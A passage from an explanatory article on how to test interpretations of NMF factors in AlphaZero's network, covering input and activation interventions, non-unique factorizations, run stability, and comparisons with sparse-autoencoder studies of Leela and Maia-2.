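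Without such numbers, the main evidence that the two methods agree is timing. Move maps seem to develop over the first few blocks, and probes for threats improve over the same blocks. But each convolution covers only a short distance on the board, so almost anything that depends on distant pieces would develop gradually over those blocks. The timing would therefore look much the same if the factors and the probes captured different things.

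## How far the readings have been tested

McGrath and colleagues write in the preprint that an interpretation of a factor becomes definitive only once someone has validated it quantitatively, ideally by changing the input. They report no such test for any of the four factors they interpreted. The network's weights are not public, so only DeepMind can run these tests on AlphaZero itself.

### Changing the position

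Factor 11 of block 3 would be the easiest to test. If it counts the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, it should change by a predictable amount whenever a piece appears or disappears.

Suppose the opponent has a knight on f6 and a rook on e8, and the squares from e7 down to e4 are empty. Both pieces can move to e4, so the count there is two. Without the knight, the count should fall to one on e4, and it should also fall by one on squares that only the knight could reach. If the opponent's queen is on d8, the knight was blocking its diagonal, so the count should rise on f6, g5 and h4. A factor that only responded to nearby knights would not show that rise.

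To run the test, one would compute the activations with and without the knight, solve for the weights with the factors held fixed, and compare the two maps. Let $\Delta n_s$ be the predicted change in the count on square $s$, and $\Delta\omega_s$ the actual change in the factor's weight. A suitable score over many altered positions would be

$$1-\frac{\sum_s\big(\Delta\omega_s-\alpha\,\Delta n_s\big)^2}{\sum_s(\Delta\omega_s)^2},$$

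where $\alpha$, fitted on separate positions, converts a number of pieces into the factor's arbitrary units. A score of 1 would mean that the reading predicted every change exactly, and 0 that it did no better than predicting no change at all.

The same test could show whether the factor counts possible moves or guards. If the knight were back on f6 and one of the opponent's own pawns stood on e4, a count of moves would drop from two to zero, but a count of guards would stay at two.

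AlphaZero's input includes the preceding positions, so removing a knight from only the current board creates an impossible history. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) avoids this problem in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, by using a version retrained to consider only the current board. For AlphaZero, a tester could remove the knight from the earlier boards as well.

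Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) have already run a simpler numerical check on Leela. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they broke down its layers into thousands of features without using a list of concepts, then tested their interpretations of those features against the rules of chess. They interpreted one feature as the moves of the player's bishop. The bishop could reach 98.7% of the squares where the feature was active, and the feature was active on 85.8% of the squares the bishop could reach. For a knight feature, the figures were 100% and 61.3%. AlphaZero's move maps appear to be the same kind of feature, but nobody has published such figures for them.

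### Changing the activations

Even if factor 11 passed the input test, AlphaZero might not use it. To find out, one could subtract the factor's contribution from every square after block 3,

$$\tilde z_s = z_s-\omega_{s,11}\,f_{11},$$

set any negative results to zero, and let the remaining blocks run as usual. If the move probabilities changed much more than they did after subtracting an unrelated pattern of the same size, the later blocks must depend on this one. That would still not show that it counts moves, which is why both tests are necessary.

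Researchers have used interventions of this kind on Leela for some time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that Leela solves correctly. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, and copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Leela's preference for the correct move was unusually sensitive to copying at the square where the third move of the solution would land, which is causal evidence that the network looks ahead.

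Lin and colleagues tested Leela on a position where White could give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gave that move a probability of only 28.8%. When they removed White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn in place and suppressed only the g2 activation of a feature that detects the player's pawns, it rose to 90.6%. The close match suggests that Leela gets most of the information it uses about this pawn through that feature.

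A weak effect is harder to interpret. In the same position, Lin and colleagues blocked the information about White's bishop that three features bring to h7. The mate depends on that bishop, but the probability of the mate fell only to 23.35%. They suggest that similar features in different layers can partly replace one another. AlphaZero might likewise spread its information about moves over several factors, or compute it again after block 3, so a small effect from removing factor 11 would not prove that the network does not use that factor.

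In the online discussion of the preprint, one commenter doubted that NMF could show that AlphaZero uses concepts, because it looks at the network's weight matrices at "a very crude level". McGrath and colleagues factorized the activations, not the learned weights, though the entries of $\Omega$ are also called weights, which may have caused the confusion. The doubt is still reasonable, because NMF can show that a pattern is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors described its aim as "meta-interpretability", or finding out whether interpretation is possible.

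### Other factors that fit equally well

A more basic problem is that NMF can have several equally good solutions. The three-square example has another exact one:

$$h_1=(4,1,2,3),\qquad h_2=(2,2,1,6).$$

These are simply the activations of squares B and C, and square A is $(h_1+h_2)/3$.

| Square | Weight on $f_1$ | Weight on $f_2$ | Weight on $h_1$ | Weight on $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
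| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The map of $f_1$ shades all three squares, with A and C equally dark, while the map of $h_1$ leaves C blank. Someone trying to interpret $h_1$ would look for a property that C lacks. Both pairs have zero reconstruction error, so the error gives no reason to prefer one. The pair $f_1+s f_2$ and $f_2+t f_1$ fits perfectly for any $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1/2, so there are infinitely many solutions.

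Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, review the conditions that rule this out. An exact factorization with two factors is unique, apart from the order and scale of the factors, only if each factor has a channel where the other is zero and a square where the other has no weight. The original pair meets the channel condition, but every square contains some of both factors. If the data included one square with only $f_1$ and another with only $f_2$, no other solution would fit.

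With 36 factors, the solution is certain to be unique if every factor has a channel and a square to itself. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) explains that the requirement on squares is called the "pure-pixel" assumption in the analysis of hyperspectral images, where each pixel may mix several materials. The requirement seems demanding for AlphaZero, because some square's activations would have to record how many opposing pieces could move there and nothing that any other factor covers, such as which piece stands on it.

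A looser condition also guarantees uniqueness, but according to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the two tables are unlikely to both meet it in practice. These theorems also assume an exact reconstruction, while AlphaZero's factors only approximate the activations, so they don't guarantee that the published factors are the only good ones. But Gillis and Rajkó prove that some factors can be unique when others are not, so the move maps could be reliable even if much of the rest is arbitrary.

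### Repeating the factorization

The practical test is to repeat NMF from different random starting values and see which factors recur. McGrath and colleagues do not report doing this. If the diagonal-move factors appeared in nearly every run, they would be unlikely to be accidents of a single run.

The runs would have to be independent. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), a critique of stability claims for a related method, warns that runs can agree simply because they share starting values. By default, some NMF software calculates the same starting values every time, so changing the random seed may change nothing. Cosine similarity, a common measure of agreement, is never negative for non-negative patterns and can be high for quite different ones. For example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ score 0.82 out of 1.

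If a factor did not reappear in a new run, the new factors might still contain its information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Many of the features that changed between runs came from the same low-dimensional space, which each run had divided up differently. The two solutions for the three squares are related in this way, since each $h$ is a mixture of the two $f$s. A useful test would therefore be whether a combination of new factors reproduces the map of a missing one.

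Changing the number of factors, $K$, would test whether the readings depend on the arbitrary choice of $K=36$. With a smaller $K$, the one-directional factor in block 1 might merge with factors for other directions, and with a larger $K$, the full diagonal map in block 3 might split by direction.

Some evidence suggests that 36 factors are too few for the last blocks. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) found that layer 19 activations from human games varied in 7,857 independent directions. NMF has only 2,304 weights per position, so it must discard thousands of those directions, though many of them may hardly matter. The reconstruction error would show how much the approximation loses, but McGrath and colleagues do not report it in their account of the method.

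### Is block 18 a map of good moves?

One could test factor 22 of block 18 by comparing each square's weight with the total probability that the network gives to moves ending there. Another test would be to change the position. For example, if the player's queen can capture an undefended queen on d2, adding a defender turns a free capture into an even trade. Square d2 should then become lighter if the factor maps good moves, but could stay dark if it maps valuable pieces open to capture.

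It is less obvious which move probabilities to use. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's move-selecting stage to the activations after each of its 15 layers to get move preferences at every depth. Through the middle layers, the ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking, and agreement rose sharply only near the end. When versions of different depths played each other, the 14-layer version was rated 1,670 and the complete network 2,268.

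Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output did not. They suspected that the late layers favoured safe play too strongly. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

If AlphaZero's last blocks revise its move preferences, as Leela's do, factor 22 could accurately map the moves that look good at block 18 and still disagree with the final probabilities. A fair test would also apply the policy head directly to block 18. AlphaZero may behave differently from Leela, though, because its network is convolutional, while Leela is a transformer, in which a single layer can pass information between any two squares.

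Lin and colleagues found a feature late in Leela's network that resembles a map of chosen moves. When active, it marked the destination of the network's preferred move in 99.2% of cases. This makes the reading of factor 22 more plausible, but Leela has a use for such a feature that AlphaZero lacks, because Leela scores each move from both its starting square and its destination, while AlphaZero's policy head works from the starting square.

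### Newer ways of finding concepts

Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that humans do not already have. They used a different method from NMF, looking for sparse patterns of activation that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred than along inferior lines. They kept a pattern only if example positions helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, and if the pattern fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games. The first requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, partly because the weaker version had to disagree with AlphaZero on most of the examples.

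*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports that Schut and colleagues then taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, including Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the original study. The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before they studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. They call this a proof of concept, and note that differences in puzzle difficulty or a greater readiness to consider strange moves could explain part of the gain. The study doesn't test any of the NMF factors, which describe single positions rather than plans. It does show that researchers can check whether a pattern is useful before anyone has named it, and they could try something similar with the unexplained factors.

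Most recent work on chess networks uses sparse autoencoders or related methods. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of different strengths, and measured how well individual features detected 93 labelled chess concepts. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, compared with NMF's 36 factors per block. With that many features, some will match a concept by chance, so the best matches need checking on new positions.

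The newer methods may not always be better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the factors but not in their weights, has been competitive with sparse autoencoders in small tests. Large comparisons are scarce. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which compared the methods on image networks, notes that autoencoders can learn from data in small batches, which makes them more practical for very large datasets. That advantage matters less for a table with 256 columns. There appears to be no published comparison of NMF and sparse autoencoders on a chess network.

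No published study seems to use the 36,000 maps McGrath and colleagues released. Later papers tend to cite their work for its probes, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) does.
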